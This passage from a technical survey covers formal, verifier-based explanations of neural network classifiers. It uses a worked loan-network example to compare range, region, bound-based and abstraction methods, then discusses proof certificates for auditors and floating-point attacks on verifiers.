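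On real images, the explanations were much longer. They averaged 8.8 prototypes for MNIST, 24.9 for cars, 41.4 for CIFAR-10 and 239.3 for birds. For CIFAR-100, where the network started with ten prototypes for each of the 100 classes, the average was 896.6. Soria and colleagues conclude that the usual ten prototypes rarely guarantee the decision.

They also tried explanations made of pairs, each a prototype and a location in the image. A location's distance to one prototype limits its distance to the other prototypes, by the triangle inequality. This brought the CIFAR-10 average down to 8.7 pairs. For birds, the average was 671 pairs when the network was right and 98,000, every possible pair, when it was wrong. A very long explanation may therefore be a useful warning that the network is wrong.

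Soria and colleagues concede that explanations of this size are hardly readable. They regard this as a finding about prototype networks, but their method may be partly responsible. The test lets all the unlisted activations take their worst values at once, and possibly no image produces that combination. A failed test therefore does not prove that a counterexample exists, and some of the listed prototypes may be unnecessary. The prototypes also have no names (labels such as "beak" and "neck patch" were added for readers), so a user has to decide what each one represents.

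### Ranges instead of exact values

An applicant with an income of 0.83, a repayment record of 0.9 and a postcode score of 0.2 has s = 0.43, so the network approves the loan. The only minimal explanation is {x1, x2}. Written as a rule, this is "income = 0.83 and repayment record = 0.9", which applies to almost nobody else. It also doesn't show whether an income of 0.82 would have been enough.

In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) start from a minimal explanation and widen each value to a range. The decision must hold for every combination of values within the ranges, and no range can be widened further while the others stay as they are. Their algorithm takes the features one at a time. For the applicant's income, it first checks that the approval holds for any higher value up to 1, then lowers the bottom of the range in small steps until the verifier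 finds a refusal. The result is "income above 0.6 and repayment record at least 0.9".

The applicant learns from this that income could have fallen by almost 0.23 without changing the decision, as long as the repayment record stayed at 0.9 or more. An auditor gets a rule to check against other applicants.

This requires more verifier calls. With steps of 0.01, finding the lower limit for income takes 23 calls. Steps of 0.1 take three but stop at 0.63. Repeated halving finds the limit to within 0.01 in seven calls. Izza and colleagues tested their method on random forests, which compare each feature with a finite list of thresholds, so their running times are weak evidence of how long the method would take on neural networks.

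For ReLU networks, a MILP solver can find the limit directly. Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) call this method Onestep in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*. In the loan network, the solver would find that 0.6 is the highest income at which an applicant with a repayment record of 0.9 can still be refused.

The ranges also depend on the order in which the features are widened. Widening income first leaves no slack, so the repayment record can't fall below 0.9. Widening the repayment record first changes the rule to "income at least 0.83 and repayment record above 0.67". Both rules are correct, but they suggest different things about which feature had slack.

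A second method, Twostep, limits the early expansions to leave room for later ones. For example, if income could at first fall only to 0.75, the repayment record could fall almost as far. In tests on 12 datasets with ReLU networks and linear classifiers, Rocha Filho and colleagues found that Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.6% more instances than Onestep's but took about 56% more computing time.

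### Reading a region off the proof

Whatever the postcode score, this approval is guaranteed whenever income and repayment record add up to more than 1.5. Separate ranges can't express this trade-off. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) therefore allow an explanation to be any condition on the inputs that guarantees the decision, and call it a space explanation. Their tool, SpEXplAIn, finds such conditions by Craig interpolation.

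Suppose two statements A and B cannot both be true. A Craig interpolant is a third statement that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that appear in both. Here A gives the applicant's three values, while B contains the network's equations and the condition s ≤ 0. They share only x1, x2 and x3, so the interpolant is a condition on the inputs. Because the interpolant contradicts B, every applicant who meets the condition gets the loan.

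The solver constructs the interpolant from its proof that A and B conflict. One such proof uses the fact that a ReLU's output is never below its input, so h1 is at least x1 + x2 − 1. If s ≤ 0, it follows that

x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 1.5

But the applicant's values add up to 1.93. A's side of this conflict gives the interpolant x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 1.93. Negating B's side gives a more general one, x1 + x2 + x3 > 1.5. SpEXplAIn offers five interpolation algorithms, which produce stricter or more general conditions.

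The table compares the rules for this applicant by the share of all possible inputs they cover. The network approves 65% of them.

| Rule | Share covered |
|---|---|
| income = 0.83, record = 0.9 | 0% |
| income above 0.6, record at least 0.9 | 4% |
| income at least 0.83, record above 0.67 | 5.6% |
| sum of all three above 1.5 | 50% |

The last rule is by far the most general, but the three features are interchangeable in it, so it doesn't show that a postcode score above 0.5 is enough to secure the loan. Another proof, which uses only the fact that x3 is never negative, would give the rule x1 + x2 > 1.5, which leaves out postcode. Labbaf and colleagues criticise earlier methods for depending on the order of the features, but their own explanations depend on which proof the solver finds.

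*Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020) had already used interpolants to explain neural networks, but in a statistical form, typically as conditions on a hidden layer.

### SpEXplAIn's results

Labbaf and colleagues tested three networks. The times and sizes below are averages per explanation for one of the more general algorithms. A condition is a single equation or inequality.

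| Dataset | Inputs | Classes | Hidden units | Conditions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 2 | 50 | 51.0 | 0.04 |
| Obesity | 15 | 7 | 40 | 46.1 | 0.30 |
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 200 | 209.0 | 10.42 |

The number of conditions is almost exactly the number of hidden units plus the number of rival classes. This suggests that the formula mostly states which units were on or off for the input, plus one comparison per rival class. If so, it covers only inputs with the same on-off pattern, and its length grows with the size of the network.

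On the heart network, they also computed the other two forms of explanation:

| Form | Features no longer fixed to one value | Conditions | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Region | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The region needs only one call, but the ranges need less than a fifth as many conditions as the region. In pairwise checks, neither contained the other, so the region was not simply the more general form, even though it leaves no feature fixed.

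When Labbaf and colleagues enlarged digit images from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, SpEXplAIn's running time hardly changed because it makes a single call to its solver, while VeriX's rose steeply. When they added hidden layers, SpEXplAIn slowed down more than VeriX, probably because its solver has no optimisations for neural networks.

A doctor can make little use of an explanation with 51 inequalities. SpEXplAIn can drop conditions that are unnecessary for the proof, which makes the explanation shorter and more general. With one algorithm, exhaustive pruning reduced the heart explanations from 51 conditions to 3.8 on average, but increased the time from 0.04 to 16.8 seconds. On the obesity and MNIST networks, exhaustive pruning exceeded the limit of two hours per dataset.

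The tool can also fix all but two features and plot the region for those two. For the loan applicant, fixing postcode at 0.2 gives the exact boundary x1 + x2 > 1.3, which holds only for that postcode score. Labbaf and colleagues write that some relations found this way resemble real-world phenomena. In their example, the network predicts high risk as age increases and blood pressure decreases, although high blood pressure is a well-known risk factor. The proof establishes only how the network behaves, but a plot like this can help a doctor notice when that behaviour looks wrong.

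In *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) use geometry to make the formulas readable. One technique, as Kolárik and colleagues describe it, finds the point with the smallest norm in the region, which for a digit is roughly the darkest image the explanation allows. Pixels that become much darker than in the original can vary widely, while those that stay bright are more tightly constrained. Kolárik and colleagues acknowledge that readability and generality often conflict. For a loan decision with a few features, ranges seem the better default, since an applicant can check each one separately. A region is more useful to an auditor who wants to know how far one feature can make up for another.

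## Using faster, looser proofs

A complete verifier spends much of its time splitting undecided ReLUs into cases. A program can skip the splitting and rely on bounds alone. Every set that passes this check is sufficient, but some sufficient sets fail it, so the check is sound but incomplete. Wu and colleagues prove that the deletion algorithm still returns a sufficient set. The set may not be minimal, because the algorithm keeps a feature whenever it lacks a proof that the feature can be dropped, as it does after a timeout.

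### Bounds without case splits

An incomplete check replaces each ReLU with a relaxation, a simpler outer approximation that errs only on the safe side. Suppose the weighted sum a that enters a ReLU can lie anywhere from l to u, where l is negative and u is positive. The output h then satisfies

h ≥ 0

h ≥ a

h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

To limit computation, CROWN and the similar method DeepPoly use only one of the two lower bounds for each unit. They normally pick the one that leaves less area between the lower and upper lines.

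For the loan applicant at (1, 1, 1), letting income and repayment record vary between 0 and 1 makes x1 + x2 − 1 range from −1 to 1. The lower bounds h1 ≥ 0 and h1 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1 then leave the same area, so either could be chosen. The first guarantees that the score s is at least 0.5, which proves that {x3} is sufficient. The second guarantees only that s is at least −0.5, so the proof fails even though the network approves all of these applicants.

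Suppose deletion uses the second bound and tests the features in the order x1, x2, x3. It frees income, keeps the repayment record because the bound doesn't prove that the loan is guaranteed without it, and keeps postcode because the network refuses the applicant at (0, 1, 0). The resulting set, {x2, x3}, guarantees the loan, but the repayment record is unnecessary.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect by repeating their comparison of traversal orders with DeepPoly in place of the complete verifier Marabou. The averages were:

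| Images and order | Marabou: pixels | Marabou: seconds | DeepPoly: pixels | DeepPoly: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, sensitivity | 180.6 | 174.77 | 330.8 | 106.11 |
| MNIST, random | 294.2 | 157.47 | 467.4 | 100.19 |
| GTSRB, sensitivity | 357.0 | 853.91 | 385.2 | 858.39 |
| GTSRB, random | 383.5 | 814.18 | 400.2 | 816.38 |

On MNIST with the sensitivity order, DeepPoly cut the time by 39%, but the explanations were 83% larger. They were larger even than those from Marabou with a random order. On traffic signs, DeepPoly made the explanations only 8% larger and saved no time. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance ε, which was 5% for MNIST and 0.5% for traffic signs. At the smaller distance, bounds alone usually settle the query, so Marabou rarely has to search.

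The savings are small partly because these networks are tiny. DeepPoly averages 0.14 seconds per pixel on MNIST, far more than the arithmetic for 20 ReLUs should need, so most of that time is probably overhead from setting up each call.

Bounds matter more on networks that are too large for a complete search. With DeepPoly and ε at 3%, VeriX took 31 minutes per explanation on a digit network with 50,960 ReLUs and almost two and a half hours on a traffic-sign network with 106,416. Wu and colleagues give no average sizes for these explanations and say only that they look larger than minimal ones. Without the sizes, the result is hard to judge, because the set of all pixels is also sufficient and takes no time to find.

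### Explaining a smaller network first

A feature can be tested again after a proof fails. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* runs each test on a reduced version of the network first and moves to a larger version only if the test fails. Engineers have long used this approach, known as abstraction refinement, to verify software and hardware.

To build the reduced network, the program calculates a range for each hidden unit's output over the inputs that the current test allows. It then removes units that behave alike, such as sigmoid units whose outputs all stay close to 1. (A sigmoid is a smooth activation function that levels off at 0 and 1.) To replace the removed units, the program multiplies their ranges by their outgoing weights and adds the results to the next layer.

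The reduced network outputs a range of scores for each class. A set is sufficient for the reduced network if the lowest score for the originally predicted class is at least as high as the highest score for any other class. The original network's scores always lie inside these ranges, so the set is also sufficient for the original network.

In the loan network, the program could remove h1. With postcode fixed at 1 and the other features free, h1 lies between 0 and 1, so s lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which proves the approval without h1.

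The method can fail when the removed units depend on each other. Suppose a network computes h3 − h4 + 0.5, where h3 and h4 both always equal income. The output is always 0.5. But if the program replaces each unit with the range from 0 to 1, it calculates an output range of −0.5 to 1.5.

The full procedure goes through the features in order:

1. Test whether the next feature can be free, using a network with 10% of the original units.
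2. If the proof succeeds, free the feature.
3. If it fails, take a counterexample from the reduced network and run it through the original. If the original decision changes, keep the feature.
4. If the decision doesn't change, the counterexample came from the approximation. Restore another 10% of the units and repeat the test, up to the full network.

As more features become free, the tests get harder, so the program starts each new test at the network size that worked last time.

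If every test ends in a proof or a genuine counterexample, the result is the same minimal explanation that deletion would find by testing features in the same order. The paper's proof of minimality relies on this condition, which the experiments may not always meet. The verifier, CORA, computes an outer approximation of the possible outputs, so even a test on the full network can end with neither a proof nor a counterexample. The explanation is then still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

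The experiments used a digit network with several layers of 200 sigmoid units, a convolutional ReLU network for CIFAR-10, and a convolutional sigmoid network for traffic signs. The distance limit was 0.01 for the digit and sign networks and 0.001 for the CIFAR-10 network, which was not very robust. The table gives the average time for a complete run and the average explanation size when the researchers stopped both methods at a time limit.

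| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion on the full network (seconds) | 208 | 1,838 | 23,504 |
| With reduced networks (seconds) | 122 | 1,181 | 10,235 |
| Time limit (seconds) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Size at the limit, full network (pixels) | 408.7 | 448.7 | 502.4 |
| Size at the limit, reduced networks (pixels) | 204.4 | 308.2 | 230.6 |

Reduced networks cut the time by 36% to 56%. The saving was largest on traffic signs, where a query took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the units and 15.7 seconds with 90%. On CIFAR-10, queries at the same two sizes took 0.35 and 0.93 seconds.

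The explanations differ in size only because deletion on the full network had tested fewer pixels when time ran out. With enough time, both methods would reach the same explanation.

Changing the network's size along the way matters. When the researchers kept the digit network at 10% of its units, the explanations still had 507 pixels after 100 seconds, because the bounds were too loose to free many more. At a constant 90%, they had 373 pixels, because each query was slow. The best constant size in the published results, 50%, gave 286 pixels, compared with 204 for the network that grew as needed.

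The paper also compares its average of 36 seconds per explanation on a taxiway network with the 8,815 seconds that Wu and colleagues reported for VeriX. These figures come from different computers and verifiers, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to abstraction. The new explanations contained 699 of the 1,458 pixels, but there is no comparable figure for the size of VeriX's explanations.

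A user can stop the procedure at any point and still have a sufficient set. The paper presents the intermediate sets as a more detailed view of the decision, colouring each pixel by the size of network that was enough to free it. For one traffic sign, the paper suggests that the red border is not very important, because even the smallest network could free those pixels.

That reading has the same weakness as VeriX's colour map, where the colour also depends on when the program tested the pixel. If the program tests postcode first in the loan network, even the simplest ranges are enough to free it.

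### Giving each feature a cost

Bounds can also show which features to free together. Two features that pass separate tests may not be safe to free at the same time, but *FAME* uses a linear bound that covers their combined effect.

For each rival class i, CROWN gives an upper bound on how far that class can lead the original class c:

fᵢ(x) − f_c(x) ≤ Wᵢ · x + wᵢ for all x in D

At the original input v, this bound must be negative for any feature to be freed. Its distance below 0 is the budget for that rival:

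Bᵢ = −(Wᵢ · v + wᵢ)

Freeing feature j can raise the bound by at most

cᵢⱼ = max over the allowed xⱼ of Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − vⱼ)

This is the feature's cost. If a batch's total cost is below the budget for every rival, no combination of changes to its features can alter the decision.

Freeing as many features as possible within these budgets is a knapsack problem, like packing items without exceeding a weight limit. With one rival class, the program can free features starting with those that use the least of the budget, until the next one doesn't fit. With several rival classes, each has its own budget and the problem is NP-hard. FAME can pass it to a MILP solver or use a greedy rule, which calculates what share of each budget a feature would use and picks the feature whose largest share is smallest.

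Suppose two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20, and freeing each of three features uses (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of those budgets. The features use at most 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3 of any one budget, so the greedy rule frees the third feature and then the first. The second stays fixed because freeing it too would bring the first rival's total to 12, over its budget of 10.

For the loan applicant at (1, 1, 1), refusal is the only rival, and the program needs a lower bound on s. If each feature can range from 0 to 1, the two possible bounds on h1 give different costs:

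| Lower bound on h1 | Lower bound on s | Budget | Cost of x1 | Cost of x2 | Cost of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x3 − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the first bound, freeing income and repayment record uses none of the budget, so FAME frees both and leaves {x3}, the minimum explanation. The second bound gives a larger budget, but freeing each feature uses 1 unit, so FAME can free only one. If it frees the repayment record, the result is {x1, x3}, which is sufficient but not minimal.

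Testing income again with the same bound would not help, because the total cost would be 2. FAME calls such a set an abstract minimal explanation, meaning that this relaxation cannot prove that any other single feature can be freed. An exact verifier could free income with one query.

### Tightening the domain

The first bounds are loose because they must cover changes to every feature at once. FAME therefore calculates tighter bounds for inputs that differ from v in at most m features. These bounds are valid for any batch of up to m features.

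In the loan network with m = 1, income and repayment record cannot both fall, so the sum x1 + x2 − 1 never drops below 0. The first ReLU is therefore always on and needs no approximation. However, the batch can contain only one feature.

FAME tries every value of m and frees the largest batch it finds. It then calculates new bounds for inputs in which those features are free and at most m others differ from v. It repeats these steps until it can't add another batch, then uses CROWN to test the remaining features individually. The published pseudocode checks the size of a batch before adding a feature, not after, so it allows m + 1 features, one more than the bounds cover. Implementations need to correct this error.

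To reach a minimal explanation, VeriX+ then goes back to exact methods. It first runs quick adversarial attacks, freeing one extra feature at a time. Each successful attack produces a real counterexample, which proves that the feature has to stay in the explanation. VeriX+ then tests the undecided features with Marabou.

### What the FAME experiments show

The main experiments used the four MNIST and GTSRB networks from the VeriX+ paper, with the same distance limits. The table gives the average explanation size in pixels, with the average time in seconds in brackets. All FAME figures are for the greedy rule. The VeriX+ figures come from the FAME paper's runs and differ from those Wu and colleagues published, so they are useful only for comparisons within this table.

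| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, one round | FAME, repeated | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280.2 (13.9) | 448.4 (0.4) | 225.1 (8.8) | 224.4 (13.7) |
| MNIST-CNN | 159.8 (56.7) | 190.3 (0.5) | 122.1 (5.6) | 113.5 (33.8) |
| GTSRB-FC | 313.4 (56.2) | 243.2 (1.0) | 332.7 (5.3) | 332.7 (9.3) |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338.3 (185.0) | 379.3 (1.4) | 322.4 (7.4) | 322.4 (138.1) |

On GTSRB-CNN, the paper's highlighted example, FAME took 7.4 seconds against 185 for VeriX+, and its explanations were 5% smaller. FAME's explanations can be smaller even without a proof of minimality because VeriX+ finds just one of many minimal explanations. But the 25-fold speedup is for explanations that FAME had not proved minimal, whereas VeriX+ had proved its own minimal. With the final exact pass, FAME took 138 seconds, 25% less than VeriX+. On MNIST-FC, the exact pass took nearly all the time saved.

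The exact pass removed hardly any pixels. On GTSRB-CNN, the average size did not change, so the extra 131 seconds apparently went into proving that FAME's sets were already minimal. The pass removed an average of 8.6 pixels on MNIST-CNN and less than one on the other two networks. If this holds for other networks, a user who doesn't need a proof of minimality loses little by skipping the pass.

FAME also reports a "distance to minimality" of 44 pixels for MNIST-FC and 104 for MNIST-CNN. The paper defines this distance as the number of unnecessary features that the bounds failed to free, but the reported figures count all the pixels still undecided after the attacks. They are therefore upper limits on the distance. The exact pass removed an average of less than one pixel on MNIST-FC and about nine on MNIST-CNN.

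An upper limit on how many pixels can be removed from an explanation is still useful when the exact pass is too slow. If attacks have proved that 181 of an explanation's 225 pixels are necessary, further testing can remove at most 44. The limit was much weaker on GTSRB-CNN because the attacks left 220 of 322 pixels undecided.

The GTSRB-FC results are harder to accept. The paper says that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations than VeriX+, but on this network its final explanations were 6% larger. One round also gave smaller sets on average than repeated rounds, 243 pixels against 333. This should not happen, because the repeated version tries every value of m in its first round and later rounds can only free more pixels. The two averages may cover different images, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

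In a single round, the greedy rule freed at most about nine fewer pixels on average than the exact MILP solution and ran 9 to 13 times as fast, judging by the published times. With repeated rounds, it gave slightly smaller explanations than the MILP solver on both MNIST networks, so freeing the most pixels in one round does not always lead to the smallest explanation after several.

### A residual network

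The paper's most ambitious test used ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with two residual blocks, each with a shortcut that carries the block's input past its layers. Judging by the published layer sizes, the network has a few thousand ReLUs. The test covered 100 images at ε = 2/255, with each of an image's 1,024 pixels counted as one feature. VeriX+ with Marabou consistently ran out of time or memory.

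On a deeper network, one round of FAME freed an average of only 5.5 pixels because the bounds became so loose. With repeated tightening, it freed 476 pixels, or 47% of the image, in about 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor.

The full procedure also tests the remaining pixels individually, but the paper reports that it frees an average of only 241 pixels. Extra tests should not reduce the number, and the paper does not explain the drop. The average explanation contains either about 548 or about 783 of the 1,024 pixels, depending on which figure is right. Without an exact pass, nobody knows how many of those pixels are necessary for the decision.

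FAME shows that the method can run on a residual network, but the resulting explanations are too large for a person to learn much from. According to the paper, tighter bounds, such as those from α-CROWN, should help. α-CROWN adjusts the lower line for each ReLU to suit the query, so in the loan network it could use h1 ≥ 0 when the proof needs that bound.

### Giving up part of the guarantee

Some methods scale to larger networks by proving something weaker than sufficiency. *Scaling Symbolic Methods Using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation* (Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2020) presents SMUG, which uses an SMT solver only for the first layer.

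They first tried to encode a whole digit-recognition network with a single hidden layer of 32 ReLUs. The solver searched for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the decision when all other pixels are set to 0. This condition is weaker than sufficiency because it covers only one replacement value for each missing pixel, yet the solver found an answer for only 41 of 100 images.

SMUG replaces the later layers with gradients:

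1. Score each first-layer unit by its contribution to the decision, using integrated gradients. This method adds up the gradients along a straight path from an all-zero starting point to the actual values.
2. Select the units with the highest positive scores.
3. Ask the solver for the smallest set of pixels that keeps all the selected units active when the other pixels are 0.
4. Rank the pixels in that set by the scores of the units they feed into.

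The constraints in step 3 are linear in the choice of pixels, so the solver can handle thousands of units. Sahoo and colleagues selected 3,000 units per image on Inception-v1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Across 3,304 ImageNet images, the selected regions covered 17% of the image on average.

The solver proves that the set is the smallest one that keeps the selected units active, but this doesn't guarantee that the set preserves the final decision. For example, a loan applicant at (1, 0.2, 0.4) has h1 = 0.2, h2 = 0.4 and s = 0.1, so the network approves the loan. If SMUG selects only the unit with the larger contribution, h2, then postcode alone keeps it active. But the applicant at (0, 0, 0.4) has s = −0.1 and is refused. SMUG would report postcode as the explanation, although fixing postcode doesn't preserve the decision even for the one replacement the solver checked.

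Sahoo and colleagues leave out the later layers because, they argue, an image with most of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's decision on it is unreliable evidence. That is a reasonable objection to masking, but using gradients instead gives only a heuristic map of the regions the network relies on. Sahoo and colleagues judge these maps by cropping the image to the highlighted region and checking how much of the network's confidence remains. They also show that simple tricks can score well on this measure without describing the network faithfully.

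*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* also avoids the search. It trains the network to output both its decision and a small set of features meant to preserve that decision when the other features change. Explaining a new input then takes no solver calls.

Training can make such sets likely to be sufficient, but it does not prove that any particular set is. A verifier can check a set with a single query. If a set of 100 pixels from an MNIST image passes, deletion can start from that set and needs 100 more queries instead of 784. This seems a better use of the method than relying on its output directly. Like the additive models, though, the method requires the lender to train a new network.

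### How large a network can be explained

The size of network that can be explained depends on how much has to be proved. De Palma and colleagues put the limit for minimal explanations at networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. Some networks with few inputs are exceptions, such as the aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs but only five inputs.

De Palma and colleagues found sufficient sets, without proving them minimal, for a digit network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the largest network explained this way as of late 2026. It had been trained in a way that made it easier to verify than an ordinary network of that size. They also show an explanation for a large CIFAR-10 network trained in a similar way.

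De Palma and colleagues call an explanation verifier-optimal if the verifier cannot free any more of its features while the rest stay fixed. They say that their tool FaVeX produces such explanations when it lists timeouts separately. However, when a test times out, FaVeX leaves that feature free while it tests later ones, so it can keep a feature that the verifier could have freed.

This happens in the paper's illustration with nine features. With the seventh feature fixed, the verifier proves that the eighth can be free. When the verifier times out on the seventh and FaVeX leaves it free, the verifier finds a counterexample for the eighth, so the eighth stays in the explanation. A second pass with the timed-out features fixed would remove it. FaVeX does not make this pass, so its explanations may contain features that its verifier could prove unnecessary.

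Ordinary image classifiers are larger still. The first layer of Inception-v1, a classifier from 2014, has about 800,000 units, more than three times as many as the whole digit network.

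## Checking an explanation that someone else has produced

Finding an explanation for a large network can take hours, but checking a finished one takes far fewer queries. Suppose a lender gives an auditor a model, an applicant's data and a set of features, and says the set is a minimal explanation. The auditor can check this without trusting the program that found the set. This is useful because formal explainers can be wrong. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) points to bugs in publicly available ones.

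### What the lender has to supply

The claim has a definite meaning only if it comes with:

- the exact weights, and the program that turns an application into the network's inputs;
- the perturbation domain, including the norm, ε and the scaling of the features;
- any rules about which inputs are possible;
- the treatment of ties and, for a numerical output, the tolerance δ;
- the verifier, its version and settings, and the time limit for each query.

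Rounded weights are not enough to check an explanation. At ε = 0.4999, with every feature free, the score for the applicant at (1, 1, 1) stays at or above 0.0003, so the empty set is sufficient. If the network in use subtracts 0.501 at the end instead of 0.5, the lowest score is −0.0007, so some applicants in the domain are refused and the empty set is no longer sufficient.

To repeat the work, and to judge whether timeouts may have left unnecessary features in the set, the auditor needs to know the verifier and the time limit, though neither affects whether the claim is true.

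The first check is to run the network once on the input and confirm that it produces the stated decision. The input must also obey the rules for valid inputs, or the proof may be vacuous.

### One run per feature for minimality

To show that no feature can be removed from the set S, the lender supplies one counterexample for each feature i in S. The auditor confirms that each counterexample agrees with v on every other feature in S, lies in the domain, obeys the rules and gets a different decision. Only the last check requires the network, which the auditor runs once on each counterexample. For {x1, x2}, the two refused applicants that deletion found, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), are enough.

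Deletion finds these counterexamples as it runs, and they are still valid when it finishes. Suppose it finds one for pixel 10 of an image while pixels 11 to 784 are still fixed. That counterexample has the original values at pixels 11 to 784, so it agrees with v on whichever of them end up in the explanation.

A feature that was kept because of a timeout has no counterexample, so the auditor can easily identify it. Only these features need further queries. By comparing each counterexample with the original input v, the auditor can also identify the weaker counterexamples produced by tools that leave timed-out features free during later tests.

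Counterexamples can show that a set is a minimum explanation. Every sufficient set must contain at least one of the features that a given counterexample changes. For {x3}, the counterexample (0, 0, 0) is enough, because it rules out the empty set, which is the only smaller set. With larger sets, the auditor has to solve a hitting-set problem, which may be hard but doesn't involve the network.

### A proof for sufficiency

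Establishing that S is sufficient requires an UNSAT answer from a verifier, because no number of ordinary runs of the network is enough. There may be no short way to confirm that answer. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that if every UNSAT answer had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

The auditor needs only one UNSAT answer, or one per rival class if the tool queries them separately. In a deletion run, this is the last UNSAT answer, and the auditor can ignore the hundreds of earlier proofs. Every feature tested after that answer stayed fixed, so the features fixed in that query are exactly those in the final explanation.

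The auditor can run the query on a different verifier, which guards against bugs in the first one. But the query can be slow, since it lets every feature outside S vary, and the two verifiers may share a weakness. Alternatively, the auditor can use a much simpler program to check a certificate, which is a record of the proof.

### What a certificate contains

Take the applicant at (0, 0, 0), whom the loan network refuses, and let ε be 0.6. Fixing the postcode score at 0 is sufficient for the refusal. The query looks for an input with x3 = 0, x1 and x2 between 0 and 0.6, and s ≥ 0. Since h2 equals x3, the last equation of the network is

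(A) h1 + x3 − s − 0.5 = 0

When the first ReLU is on, there is also

(B) x1 + x2 − 1 − h1 = 0

A verifier that splits on this ReLU can record one combination of equations for each case:

| Case | Equations added | Result | Largest possible left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, h1 = 0 | A | h1 + x3 − s − 0.5 = 0 | −0.5 |
| on | A + B | x1 + x2 + x3 − s − 1.5 = 0 | −0.3 |

In both cases the left-hand side should equal 0 but is always negative, so no counterexample exists. The certificate lists the split and the multipliers, here 1 for each equation used. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other.

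Isac and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou. Each certificate is a tree in which every branching is a split and every leaf holds a list of multipliers. It can also contain bounds that follow from a ReLU, such as h1 ≤ 0.2 in the example, each with the rule that justifies it. Without having to search, the checker confirms that the splits cover all cases, the rules are on an agreed list and every leaf ends in a contradiction.

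Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 queries on the aircraft collision avoidance networks and recorded a proof for each. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it. Only 77 of more than 1.46 million leaves failed the check, but one failed leaf invalidates a whole proof, so 16 of the 113 proofs (14%) failed. The SMT solver cvc5 then settled each failed leaf in under 20 seconds, and all the UNSAT answers were right.

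These certificates don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which runs before the recording starts. This gap matters for explanations because fixing many features probably lets preprocessing settle many ReLUs. The experiments also switched off several of Marabou's faster bounding methods, so the 5.7% probably leaves out the resulting slowdown. Proof production still worked with only some of the tool's features when *Marabou 2.0* came out in 2024.

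### Who checks the checker

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so rounding errors can affect it too, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a language for both running programs and proving theorems about them. Their version, Imarabou, uses exact arithmetic. They proved that its core, the use of Farkas' lemma, is correct, and proved some properties of how it handles splits. They left a proof for the entire checker to future work, and Imarabou is slower than the original.

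Exact arithmetic is practical for a single leaf. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a contradiction in d dimensions needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, which can be exact fractions. The time to check them grows only in proportion to the size of the constraints and the numbers, according to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025). But the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) therefore aims to shrink Marabou's proofs.

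*TorchLean* (2026) brings the same division of labour to the proof assistant Lean. Outside solvers produce bounds and certificates, and a small checker compares them with a formal definition of the network, so nobody has to trust the solvers. The alternative is to prove the verifier itself correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for a formal model of one component of the verifier VERAPAK. Desmartin and colleagues consider this close to infeasible for a program as large as Marabou.

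Marques-Silva wrote in 2024 that work on certified explanations had so far covered only monotonic classifiers. The loan network is monotonic, but most image networks are not.

### A correct proof about the wrong arithmetic

Even a flawless certificate applies only to the network's equations. The deployed network is a program that rounds after every step, so its result can depend on the order of the steps. For example, in single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting 100,000,000 before adding 1 gives 1.

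Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on MILP. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust around it. They then took the image in the verified domain that was closest to being misclassified and changed its pixels by tiny random amounts, around two ten-millionths of the full range, until the network's actual implementation misclassified it. This produced false proofs for digits and small colour photographs, and for each of five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library.

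The attacker here chose the input but not the network, and an attacker who supplies the network can do more. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* shows how to build networks whose real robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. A network can also behave well in exact arithmetic but switch its classes only in a particular deployment environment, and a verifier free of rounding errors would not detect this.

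Ordinary users are less exposed because most inputs are far from such a narrow margin. But explanations may be riskier than plain robustness checks, since deletion keeps freeing features as long as the decision holds, which can leave little margin.

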